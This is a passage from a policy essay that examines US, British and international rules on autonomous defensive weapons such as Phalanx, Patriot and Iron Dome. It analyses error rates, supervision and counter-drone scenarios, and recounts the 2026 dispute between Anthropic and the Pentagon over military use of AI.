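A separate clause exempts operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, but omits the conditions about local defence and time-critical or saturation attacks. Suppose an uncrewed patrol boat carries a gun that fires automatically at approaching boats. The gun could be exempt from the senior review even though a successful attack would kill nobody aboard, the operator might have several minutes to decide, and the approaching boats might have crews. Of all the directive's exemptions for weapons that can kill, this one has the weakest link to how Phalanx and Aegis have been used.

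The two remaining exemptions are less relevant here. One covers weapons that work only in semi-autonomous modes, and the other covers non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, such as some kinds of jamming.

All the exemptions depend on how the Pentagon intends to use the weapon, not on what the hardware can do. For example, a US Patriot battery that shot down a distant aircraft flying away from it, as Ukrainian batteries may have done, would not be intercepting an attack on an installation. If an operator approved the shot, the weapon would be working semi-autonomously and the directive would require nothing more. If the battery fired in automatic mode, the shot would fall outside the exception, and regional commanders may not use a weapon that way without specific approval.

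Exempt weapons must still meet the directive's general requirements. Designers must make clear to operators which actions they have to perform and which the system will perform by itself. If Patriot's designers and commanders had met that standard in 2003, the officer who ordered launchers to "ready" near Karbala might have known that the batteries would then fire. The armed services must also test the weapons under realistic conditions and watch for changes in their surroundings that require new tests.

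### What changed between 2012 and 2023

Human Rights Watch (2023) concluded that the new version revised the policy without radically changing it, and called it an inadequate response to the dangers of autonomous weapons. That is a fair description of the policy as a whole, but the exception for defensive weapons grew noticeably. The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012) described it more narrowly:

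| Condition | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Anything except humans selected as targets | Materiel targets |
| Defence on land | Static defence of manned installations | Static defence of installations with personnel, including by a weapon located elsewhere |
| Defence of ships and vehicles | Onboard defence of manned platforms | Onboard or networked defence of platforms with people aboard |
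| Defence of uncrewed vehicles | No exemption | Exempt if an operator supervises |

Adding networked defence brings the exception closer to how Aegis works. A cruiser that fires automatically at a missile heading for the carrier beside it is not defending itself, so "onboard defence" described Phalanx better than it described an escort ship. But the change also weakens two of the old safeguards. The weapon no longer has to be at the place it protects, and nothing requires its supervisor to be near enough to disable it by hand, a feature that Scharre and Horowitz stressed in 2015. A remote supervisor cannot oversee the weapon if the link between them fails.

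Aegis, Phalanx and Patriot all entered service long before 2012, so the review could not have stopped them. The exception matters most for their upgrades and successors, because a modified version of an older weapon needs senior review unless its intended use fits one of the exemptions.

The exception also applies whether the weapon follows preset numerical criteria or uses a trained AI model to label its targets, even though a model that labels targets from camera images could fail in ways a speed limit cannot. An official quoted in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (Garamone, 2023) expected AI to play a growing part in such weapons, though not in all of them.

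### US policy does not require approval of every shot

The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Horowitz (2025), whose Pentagon office wrote the revision, writes in *Autonomous Weapon Systems* that the directive deliberately omits the words "human in the loop". He calls it a myth that US policy requires a human in the loop for every shot, though officials and commentators often say it does.

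Horowitz gives Phalanx as an example. A commander authorises its use to protect the ship, and an operator switches the gun to automatic when there are more threats than a person can handle. People exercise judgement at both points, although nobody approves individual bursts. The directive also does not ban any type of autonomous weapon. The only firm requirement for a human in the loop that Horowitz identifies concerns nuclear weapons, and it comes from a separate policy document, the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review.

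His correction applies to department-wide policy. A service or a captain can still set a stricter rule. Montgomery describes the US Navy doing this on Aegis ships, and the Army did it when it stopped using Patriot's automatic mode. A requirement that a crew approve every shot may therefore come from a service or a captain, and whoever issued it can also withdraw it.

Horowitz is less convincing about safety. He writes that crews have used Phalanx safely for decades, but in 1991 USS Jarrett's gun hit USS Missouri while in automatic mode. He also argues that the ordinary checks on new weapons are enough for defensive systems. Ordinary testing revealed that Patriot sometimes mislabelled aircraft, but the Army sent it to Iraq in 2003 without fixing the problem. Two senior reviews might not have saved the Tornado either, because the battery's missing codes and overly broad criteria resulted partly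 from poor preparation in the field. But the reviewers could at least have demanded a repair before the next version entered service.

### Waivers, secrecy and the rewriting of 2026

The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review "in cases of urgent military need", but not the testing and legal review that the directive requires for every weapon it covers. A defensive weapon that already qualifies for the exception does not need the waiver.

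Outsiders cannot tell how broadly the Pentagon has interpreted the word "local", or whether anyone has asked for a waiver. The Pentagon must record its decision that a weapon needs no senior review, before development and again before fielding, but it does not have to publish the record. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), officials repeatedly refused to discuss specific weapons in connection with the process. Congress gets more information, because the defence act for 2024 requires the Pentagon to tell it of any change to the directive within 30 days, and the act for 2025 requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons until the end of 2029.

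The directive's text may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that this is the directive's first fixed revision cycle. As of early December 2026 no updated text appears to be public, so readers can still check only the 2023 version.

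The memorandum calls for faster adoption of AI and fewer barriers to its use, but it also requires that people can monitor and correct a system. It gives no instruction on defensive weapons. Senator Ruben Gallego thought the hurry might endanger US and allied troops, and in a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth he asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to use their judgement (Gallego, 2026). Patriot's history supports his concern about testing, since the 2006 trial went ahead with crews who had missed their performance goals.

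CSIS wants the revision to cover targeting software as well as the weapon that does the damage. It argues that software is itself an autonomous weapon system if it can choose targets and assign weapons to them without a person. In a networked defence, that choice may be made in a command system many kilometres from the launcher, so testing the launcher alone would miss the part most likely to mislabel an aircraft. The present definition could already cover such software, because it depends on what the system does, but saying so explicitly would leave less room for argument.

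In January 2026, Hegseth told the department to require AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026). A supplier whose model helps to label tracks could then not forbid automatic firing by contract. In November he issued guidance to speed up the purchase of counter-drone weapons, according to *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026). Many of those weapons would defend bases and so could qualify for the exception. The ordinary purchasing process is the main check on weapons that qualify, so its quality matters more when the Pentagon speeds it up.

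The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence act for 2027, finished on 10 June 2026, would write the directive's review process into law. Liang reports that it would also require weapons to allow supervision, intervention and a return to manual control, and to record the data and logic behind their choice of target. The bill would create a store of reports on failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

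That last provision would make warnings like Patriot's near misses of 1991 harder to ignore, because it would create a permanent record. But the committee gives the job of checking these weapons to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department had asked Congress to cut by two-thirds.

The House version is less detailed and defers more to the Pentagon. Cooper and Burke (2026) report in *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* that by mid-October the full House had passed its bill, while the Senate text had cleared only the committee. The 2026 act, already in force, contains nearly two dozen provisions on AI. The Institute for Law & AI highlights two of them, a steering committee on advanced AI and a common framework for assessing models, but neither sets rules for when a weapon may fire.

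### The British statement about Phalanx

In 2014 the British government stated that a human authorises the release of weapons even for Phalanx, which the Royal Navy carries. Taken literally, this would mean the Royal Navy uses only the gun's manual mode and gives up the automatic mode, which matters most against a supersonic missile.

"Authorises" may instead have a broader meaning in the statement, so that an officer who switches the gun to automatic has authorised every burst that follows. This meaning is more likely because a defence minister, Lord Astor of Hever, had told the House of Lords in March 2013 that a few naval defences could operate in an automatic mode, with naval personnel always involved in setting the parameters. The broader meaning makes the statement much weaker, because the person gives the authority before the target appears, as in Horowitz's account of the US Navy.

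In its 2017 doctrine, the British Ministry of Defence called a system autonomous only if it could understand higher-level intent, and classed machines that follow preset rules as automated. Under that definition Phalanx is not autonomous in any mode, but under the American one it is autonomous once the crew selects automatic mode. The two governments could therefore appear to disagree while describing identical practice.

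The current British standard is looser than the 2014 statement. The Cove, an Australian Army professional education website, gives it as "appropriate human oversight", from a Ministry of Defence policy of November 2024. Oversight does not imply approval of each shot. A British commander would have to check the ship's orders, which are not public, to learn whether Phalanx may fire automatically.

### Proposals for international rules

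In May 2021 the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people, along with those whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it proposed limits on the types of target, on the duration, area and scale of use, and on the situations in which armed forces use them. It also proposed requiring supervision that allows a person to intervene and switch the weapon off in time.

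Limiting Aegis's automatic fire to anti-ship missiles fits these proposals well. The ICRC suggests restricting targets to objects that are military by nature, and a missile plainly is one. A small boat may not be, so a Phalanx that fired at boats automatically would be harder to accept than the Block 1B, whose operator fires at boats by hand.

Iron Dome is a more difficult case because it protects towns, and its interceptors explode above or near them. One limit the ICRC suggests on the situations in which autonomous weapons are used is that civilians not be present. Iron Dome can meet that condition only if "present" refers to the airspace where the interception happens. The ICRC offers the condition as an example, so states have room to write a version that fits a defence over a populated area.

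States discuss such rules in a group of governmental experts that meets under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN-backed treaty on weapons that cause excessive or indiscriminate harm. In its 2023 report, adopted by consensus, the group accepted that states should, when necessary, limit the types of target, the duration, the area and the scale of operation, and give operators suitable training and instructions. The words "when necessary" leave the decision to each state. Later drafts of a possible agreement, known as the rolling text, added the idea of "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which can allow an automatic mode as long as people set its limits and watch it.

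The Cove also records a joint statement at the September 2025 talks in which 42 states considered the draft a good enough basis for starting negotiations. But the group works by consensus, so a single government can prevent agreement. Its mandate required it to report by the treaty's review conference in November 2026. A new protocol would enter into force only six months after 20 states had accepted it, so no rule from these talks can yet bind a commander, whatever the group and the conference recommended.

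The best-known opponents of autonomous weapons have not asked for the older defences to be scrapped. In 2020 the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of organisations that wants a treaty, said that Iron Dome and Phalanx seemed to stay within meaningful human control. That partly answers Scharre and Horowitz, who had objected to any rule that would cover such defences. The Campaign and the Pentagon could both accept Phalanx and still disagree about the principle, since Horowitz rejects "meaningful human control" as a standard on the grounds that many ordinary guided weapons do not meet it.

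The Campaign's acceptance is cautious, though, and does not show that every use of these systems is acceptable. Bode and Watts go further and see such exceptions as part of the problem, because the exceptions make weak human control seem normal.

### The rules beside the four limits

| Rule or proposal | Class of target | Defensive posture | Geography | Supervised activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
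| US exception for places and vehicles with people | Equipment, including crewed aircraft | Only against time-critical or saturation attacks | "Local", but the weapon may be elsewhere | Operator can intervene |
| US exception for uncrewed vehicles | Equipment | Must defend the vehicle, with no condition about time | None | Operator can intervene |
| British statement, 2014 | None | None | None | A person authorises release |
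| ICRC proposals, 2021 | Ban on targeting people, and limits on objects | None | Limits on area, with limits on duration and scale | Supervision, intervention and switching off |
| UN expert group, 2023 | Limits when necessary | None | Limits when necessary, also on duration and scale | Training and instructions |
| Campaign's view, 2020 | None | None | None | Meaningful human control |

Only the US exceptions require the weapon to be defending something. The ICRC and the UN group would allow an autonomous weapon to attack a radar or a warship if its other limits were tight enough. The US exceptions do not limit how long a crew may leave the automatic mode on. The general policy requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time its commander intends, but it sets no maximum, so that time could be a month.

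None of these texts sets a tolerable error rate. The directive comes closest by requiring the Pentagon to reduce unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" and assigning an under secretary to oversee minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it gives no numbers. Its stated aim is not the lowest possible risk, which a weapon could achieve by never firing. The texts also do not specify how few seconds make an attack time-critical or how many hours of practice a supervisor needs.

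A numerical limit on wrongful shots would be hard to enforce. If a rule allowed one in ten campaigns like that of 2003, each with two million observations of friendly aircraft, the system could make no more than one error in 20 million observations. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, testers would need about 60 million observations without an error.

Limiting the time in automatic mode makes the required error rate easier to meet and to test. If crews selected automatic for only 90 minutes of the 30-day campaign, as in the earlier example, and friendly flights were spread evenly, the system would make about 4,200 observations in that mode. One error in 42,000 would be good enough, and about 125,000 observations without a mistake would demonstrate that rate. Recorded radar tracks could supply that many. A rule that capped the minutes in automatic mode could therefore protect friendly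 aircraft better than a strict error rate that nobody could test.

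## Testing whether the precedent covers a new weapon

A new weapon can satisfy the Pentagon's exception for defensive weapons and still differ from Phalanx in ways that matter. Anyone who relies on the older systems' record therefore has to check the comparison itself. Set out in full, the argument from precedent runs:

1. Some attacks come too fast, or in too large a number, for a person to approve each shot.
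2. Armed forces have let air defences fire automatically at such attacks for decades.
3. Those defences have done little enough wrongful harm to be acceptable.
4. The new weapon has to deal with attacks that leave as little time.
5. The new weapon keeps to the limits that held down the harm from the old ones.
6. So the new weapon may fire automatically too.

The history of Aegis, Phalanx, Patriot and Iron Dome can show that some attacks leave operators no time to decide whether to fire, that armed forces have met such attacks with automatic fire, and how much harm resulted. Supporters of a new weapon have to show separately how much time its operators will have and how well its limits will hold, because the older systems' history cannot establish either.

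The historical claims also vary in strength. There is too little time for a human decision against supersonic missiles flying just above the sea and against large raids, but not against most aircraft. There is also less evidence of automatic firing than one might expect after decades of service. Phalanx has fired automatically, and Patriot batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles in 1991 and 2003. But accounts differ on whether Iron Dome fires automatically, and Captain Galluch spent months in the Gulf with no Aegis doctrine active.

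Among the fatal accidents described so far, only Lieutenant White's death near Karbala probably followed a launch that nobody meant to order. No public source gives the hours that any of the four systems has spent in an automatic engagement mode, so we can't tell from this one death whether the rate of such accidents is low or high.

### Whether decades of use show that the limits work

Some of the best support for the older systems comes from opponents of autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts quote the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, which accepted Iron Dome and Phalanx in 2020 because they work within tight parameters in fairly controlled surroundings, aim at munitions and not at people, and give a person a chance to override them. Supporters can add that armed forces have tightened the limits after failures, as the US Army did when it gave up Patriot's automatic mode.

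Bode and Watts set out to test that view and included Phalanx and Iron Dome in their catalogue partly because others had called them unproblematic. The catalogue covers 28 systems that at least 60 states have operated: 11 close-in weapons, 11 area defences and six defences against ballistic missiles. It records how upgrades changed each system's automated functions. It also gives, where available, the time from detection to firing and the number of targets each system can handle at once, as rough measures of how much room a person has to decide.

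They then examined five shootdowns by four of the systems. Three were the familiar cases of Iran Air 655 in 1988 and the Tornado and the F/A-18 in 2003. In the other two, a Buk missile system shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine in 2014, and a Tor-M1 shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 over Tehran in 2020.

They argue that a long run of software updates gradually reduced operators to passive supervision, and that this lower standard of human control became normal without any single decision that anyone could have debated. The same weaknesses recurred in the accidents, including too much trust in the computer, ignorance of its known faults and only seconds to think.

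The study relies on public sources, including manufacturers' brochures, ministry fact sheets and press reports. Bode and Watts warn that these sources may overstate or understate what a system can do, that ministries rarely publish failed tests, and that the word "autonomous" has different meanings across sources. They describe their entries as "more indicative rather than as definite". They also could not see the rules of engagement, so a system in the catalogue may have an automatic mode that its crews never use.

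That last limit is the most serious, because a list of what machines can do shows that human control could have weakened, but not that crews gave it up. The accidents do show what crews did, but Bode and Watts chose these cases because they went wrong, and had no matching set of successful engagements. People also ordered the shot at the Iranian airliner, so it was not a case of automatic firing, and the same is probably true of the shot at the Tornado.

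But Bode and Watts argue that approval means little when the operator lacks the time or knowledge to refuse, whichever mode the system is in. Their argument fits the Tornado shootdown better than the Vincennes case, where the crew had correct data and overlooked it.

Their study therefore shows that human control can exist in name only, but it is weaker evidence that such control declined across all 28 systems. Its most useful part for judging a new weapon is a set of conditions for operators. They must understand how the system selects targets, including its known faults. They must also know enough about the situation, partly from sources other than the system, and be able to question the targets it selects and abort an attack. Patriot did not meet those conditions in 2003, but that does not justify accepting a new weapon that also fails to meet them.

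### A counter-drone weapon guarding a base

In August 2025 Lieutenant General Sean Gainey, head of US Army Space and Missile Defense Command, said he wanted defences that identify a threat and then "auto-select the right interceptor". Defense One's *Drone defenses will need to act first, ask later, commander says* reported this as a call for systems trustworthy enough to fire without a person involved, and cited Phalanx as a precedent. "Act first, ask later" is the headline's wording, and Gainey's quoted words would also fit a system that picks the interceptor and waits for approval. He put more weight on adding sensors, intelligence and people than on autonomy.

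Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, went further in March 2026. He asked who could oppose a laser that shoots down drones autonomously while soldiers sleep on their base, according to SecurityWeek's *Pentagon’s Chief Tech Officer Says He Clashed With AI Company Anthropic*.

Few people would object to the purpose, but the case for automatic fire depends on how many drones come and how late the base detects them. Suppose a radar finds a small drone 3 km away, flying at 30 metres per second, and the weapon must destroy it at least 300 metres from the base. The drone reaches that point in 90 seconds. Allowing 10 seconds to form and classify the track, 10 for an interceptor to launch and reach the drone, and 15 in reserve for a second attempt leaves the operator 55 seconds to decide. (All the figures in this example are illustrative.)

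At 10 seconds per decision, one operator could approve shots at five such drones. Fifty drones at once would require ten operators or an automatic mode. If buildings hid a single drone until it was 1 km away, the operator would have about three seconds and no time for a second attempt. A swarm or a late detection can therefore justify automatic fire, but a lone drone detected early enough does not. An operator could also approve fire at a whole swarm with one decision, since little except a flock of birds arrives like that.

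**Target class.** A small drone has nobody aboard, so a correct shot kills no one in the air. But small drones are hard to define by speed and height, because birds and the base's own drones fly at similar speeds and heights. Suppose the radar tracks 300 harmless objects a day and one hostile drone a month. If the system mislabels one harmless object in a thousand, it will fire at nine harmless objects for every hostile drone. That may be acceptable if the nine are birds and cheap drones, much as Israel accepted interceptors fired at bullets, but not if one is a helicopter. The class must therefore exclude anything that large, regardless of its IFF response.

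**Area.** The danger to people nearby depends on the weapon. The Bumblebee V2 is a small multirotor drone that destroys its target by colliding with it. The US military bought it under a $5.2 million agreement in January 2026, with deliveries due from March (DVIDS, *JIATF-401 Acquires Advanced Kinetic Counter-Drone System to Enhance Warfighter Lethality*, 2026). In July, Army Rangers trained with it for five days for the defence of US installations (Scher, *Rangers assess Bumblebee V2 at Fort Benning for homeland defense*, 2026).

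When one small drone rams another, both fall on whatever is below. The Marine Corps' MADIS, a vehicle-mounted system, can instead fire a 30 mm cannon or a Stinger missile, but stray shells could land well outside the base. A laser fires no shells, but its beam continues past the target and may endanger an aircraft far behind it. Defense One notes that a ship in open water is unlikely to cause a disaster by firing at an approaching boat. Firing from a base beside a town is riskier.

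**Defensive role.** A drone that hovers outside the fence and films is a nuisance and perhaps dangerous, but it isn't about to hit anything, so a test of its path like the one Phalanx applies would leave it alone. The base commander may still want it brought down, and has time to give the order. A gun's reach is limited by its range, but an interceptor drone can chase its target, so someone must also set the distance at which it turns back.

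**Activation.** Protecting soldiers while they sleep, as Michael describes, could mean leaving the automatic mode on for eight hours every night. That is 240 hours a month, or 160 times the 90 minutes in the earlier Patriot example. Someone on a base is awake all night and could instead switch the mode on when a separate sensor reports a swarm.

The orders would have to be clear, because a commander who is unsure when to shoot at a drone can't set sensible conditions for automatic fire. They have not always been clear. The Department of War said its inspector general found that "unclear and inconsistent policies" had left important installations exposed to drones. The inspector general closed the first recommendation in February 2026.

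The weapons that US forces adopted in 2026 do not show that the question of supervision is settled. In July, the Marine Corps chose a gun called Bullfrog for counter-drone work. Its maker, Allen Control Systems, calls it an "autonomous weapon system" in an announcement that Soldier Systems Daily (2026) printed, but that describes the product, not the orders its crews will have.

The Department of War describes counter-drone systems in use in the Middle East as having autonomous targeting while soldiers keep the decision "over the use of lethal force". This description could still allow automatic fire without a person approving each shot, because destroying an uncrewed drone may not count as lethal force.

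The precedent therefore fits this weapon well during a swarm attack, in airspace the base has cleared, with a trained operator watching. It fits poorly on an ordinary night, when most of what the radar detects is harmless and an operator has time to check.

### A drone that searches for launchers

Supporters of an armed drone that searches enemy territory for missile-launching lorries and attacks one without human approval can also point to a shortage of time. Modern air defence crews can "hide, shoot and scoot", a phrase Bode and Watts quote, and crews of launchers that fire at cities can do the same.

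But the time pressure is of a different kind. Suppose a launcher stays where it is for five minutes after firing, and a drone 3 km away finds it at once. The drone needs 10 seconds to classify the vehicle and, at 50 metres per second, a minute to reach it. An operator with a video link would have 230 seconds to decide whether to attack. The usual obstacle is the link, which the enemy may jam. Phalanx is not a precedent for firing automatically when the link is broken, because its crew is on the same ship and can switch it off by hand.

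Launchers are also a harder class of target than missiles. A launcher has a crew, so a correct attack will often kill people, whereas a correct interception of a missile kills no one aboard it. A parked launcher also has no distinctive speed or altitude, and it looks like a lorry or, from some angles, like a tanker or a mobile crane.

Suppose drones search 400 square kilometres of countryside containing 5,000 ordinary lorries and one launcher. They recognise the launcher nine times in ten and mistake one ordinary lorry in a thousand for a launcher. If there are enough drones to hit everything they identify as a launcher, they would hit an average of five ordinary lorries and 0.9 launchers, so about 85 per cent of the attacks would be mistakes.

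A narrower search can reduce the errors. Radars can trace a missile back to where it came from, as the US Army's mortar-locating radars did in Iraq. If the drone may search only the area the launcher could have reached since then, at 10 metres per second, the same sensor does much better:

| Drone arrives | Search radius | Ordinary lorries inside | Share of attacks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
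| 50 seconds after the launch | 0.5 km | 10 | 1% |
| 2 minutes after | 1.2 km | 57 | 6% |
| 5 minutes after | 3 km | 353 | 28% |
| No launch traced | Whole 400 square km | 5,000 | 85% |

To reach 1 per cent while searching the whole area, the drone would have to misidentify fewer than one lorry in 550,000. Limiting where and when it searches has the same effect as cutting the sensor's error rate by a factor of 550.

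The traced launch also gives the drone something like a defensive role, since it strikes the source of an attack already under way. But the launcher isn't approaching anything and has already fired its missile, so destroying it prevents the next attack, which may be hours away. This is defensive only in the looser sense that would also cover Ukraine's ambush of the A-50.

With a drone like the Harpy, the commander makes the last human decision at launch. The drone can then search for hours, long enough for a road that was empty at launch to fill with people leaving a town. On an Aegis ship, the officer who turns the key can turn it back within seconds. If the drone has lost its link, nobody can recall it, and the commander may not know what it has attacked.

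The Phalanx precedent does not justify the drone, because the limits on class, posture and supervision are all missing or much weaker. Supporters can reply that the next missile may kill dozens of people, and that waiting for perfect identification would lead to more deaths than it prevented. That could be true in some wars, but it would be a reason to judge the drone like any other strike weapon, by the importance of the target and the expected harm to civilians.

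### Preset criteria and trained models

To pick a launcher out of traffic, a drone needs a trained model, which is software that learns to label images from many examples. No list of speeds and altitudes can distinguish a launcher from other vehicles. Some of the counter-drone systems the Department of War describes also use computer vision.

A commander can read preset criteria. After the Tornado was lost, the RAF board could identify which ones had been too broad. People had chosen those criteria and other people could correct them, although Bode and Watts write that Patriot's algorithm was "trained on a data set".

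A trained model gives a label, usually with a score, but no list of conditions that a commander could check. Raising the score required for firing will reduce mistaken shots, but it will also let more real targets through. There may be no setting that prevents one particular mistake, such as firing on a damaged friendly drone as it returns. To prevent that, the developers would have to collect examples, retrain the model and test it again.

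Models also have advantages. Hawley complained that Patriot's rules failed on ambiguous cases, and a model trained on thousands of such cases may handle them better. Michael told Pirate Wires, a technology publication, that AI might help a future missile shield tell a decoy from a warhead. A camera can also distinguish a bird from a quadcopter when radar shows only two small, slow objects.

Testing is harder to keep up to date. At a base with 9,000 harmless tracks a month, it would take more than three months to collect the 30,000 error-free observations needed to show that the error rate is below one in 10,000. If the developers retrain the model during that time, the new version may make different mistakes. Running recorded images through each version overnight helps, but the recordings will not include enemy or friendly drones introduced later.

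Combining preset limits with a model would be safer than relying on the model alone. The weapon would fire only if a track met the limits on height, course and distance and the model labelled it a hostile drone. If the limits let through one harmless object in 1,000, and the model mislabels one in 100 of those, the weapon would fire on only one harmless object in 100,000. It would also miss more real attackers, because two tests that each detect 95 per cent of them will together detect about 90 per cent.

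That calculation assumes the two tests fail for unrelated reasons. If both sides fly the same commercial quadcopter, a friendly one approaching the base could pass both tests.

### When each side's speed becomes the other's reason

Phalanx came out of the competition between attack and defence. In 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with Soviet-supplied missiles, and navies realised that their defences were too slow against missiles flying low over the sea. Bode and Watts call the demand for faster reactions a kind of self-fulfilling prophecy, because each step towards automation becomes a reason for the next. They quote Vice Admiral Jon Hill, then director of the US Missile Defense Agency, who said in 2019 that at today's speeds there was "no other answer" than to use artificial intelligence.

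Gainey described the same process from the defender's side in 2025. In his account, adversaries put autonomy into their drones to evade American defences, and the defences are changing to defeat that autonomy.

Suppose a base with one operator can approve five shots in the time available. It adopts an automatic mode that needs one second per target, and can now handle 55. The attacker then sends 60. The limit may now be the number of interceptors rather than the speed of decisions, but the base can't easily return to human approval, because its operator can still approve only five shots. Automatic fire has given the base a temporary advantage and left it dependent on the machine.

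Not every fast system makes the other side faster in this way. Phalanx destroys missiles close to its own ship and doesn't threaten the enemy's ships, so it gives the enemy no reason to fire sooner. But if searching drones can find and destroy launchers within minutes, the launchers' owner has a reason to fire early or to let a machine decide when to fire. The drones then create part of the time pressure they were meant to deal with.

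A false alarm is also more dangerous when both sides respond automatically. If each response has a 50 per cent chance of provoking another, one mistaken shot leads to two shots on average, counting the first. At 90 per cent it leads to ten. A person who stops to check can lower that chance, but only if a person decides on the response and has time to check. After the false Iron Dome alarm in 2018, an Israeli tank crew, not a second automatic system, did the shelling.

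Anyone who claims that speed requires automatic fire should therefore explain why time is short. The defender has to accept an enemy missile's speed, but if time is short because of the defender's own choices, such as sending drones to hunt launchers or parking a battery beside an airfield, the defender could gain time in other ways.

### Missile defence in the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

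Missile defence was a central example in a dispute over whether the US military could use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, without the company's limits. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, reported that the two sides clashed over missile defence in early December 2025. Michael asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the company would refuse to help if hypersonic missiles were heading for the United States and Anthropic's AI could stop them. People familiar with the government's view said Amodei replied that the Pentagon should check with Anthropic during the attack.

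Anthropic called that account "patently false" and said every version of its proposed contract would have allowed missile defence and similar uses. A Washington Post story, published in The Philadelphia Inquirer as *The hypothetical nuclear attack that escalated the Pentagon’s showdown with Anthropic* (2026), reports the same disagreement but describes the weapon as an intercontinental ballistic missile and dates the meeting to January. No transcript is public, so the exact exchange remains uncertain. But Michael himself later said that Anthropic had offered exceptions, first for the hypersonic missile and then for a drone swarm.

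He objected to listing exceptions because, he said, according to SecurityWeek, "I can't predict for the next 20 years" what the military might use AI for. The Pentagon insisted on "all lawful use". Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon designated it a supply chain risk, which cut off its defence work.

Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, wrote that fully autonomous weapons might prove critical for national defence but that current frontier AI was not reliable enough to power them. He defined them as weapons that take people out of the loop entirely and automate choosing and attacking targets. A supervised Phalanx may fall outside that definition, although it would count as autonomous under the Pentagon's directive. In its *Complaint for Declaratory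 and Injunctive Relief*, filed in March 2026, Anthropic added that nobody had trained or tested Claude for lethal autonomous warfare without human oversight.

Michael's example was Golden Dome, a planned US missile shield that would put some weapons in space. He described having only 90 seconds to respond to a Chinese hypersonic missile, and called an autonomous response low-risk because it would happen in space against something attacking the United States. The type of target, the place and the defensive purpose do resemble those of the older defences, and space has fewer bystanders than any base.

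The 90 seconds are weaker evidence than Michael suggests. In the earlier example of a slower sea-skimming missile, 90 seconds of warning left the crew 52 seconds to decide. An interceptor in orbit might use up more of the warning time. If it took 60 seconds to reach the missile and the system took 10 to classify it, 20 would remain, enough to approve an obvious shot but not to resolve a doubt. An operator could approve a shot from the ground as long as the link held, so human approval wouldn't require stationing people in space to do the shooting, which Michael told Pirate Wires would be impractical.

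Bode and Watts point to another obstacle, a 1987 US law that allows ballistic missile defences to use lethal force only "by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority". They write that nobody has defined the phrase. If the law covers Golden Dome, an officer who switches on an automatic mode after a launch warning might comply with it, but leaving the mode on for a year would be much harder to justify.

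Michael was right that nobody can list every future use in advance, but a contract can state conditions instead. It could permit automatic fire at uncrewed objects approaching a defended place, for a fixed period, if a supervisor could stop it and the model had passed tests for that task. A new missile shield or counter-drone gun could then qualify without another negotiation, but a drone that hunts for launchers could not.
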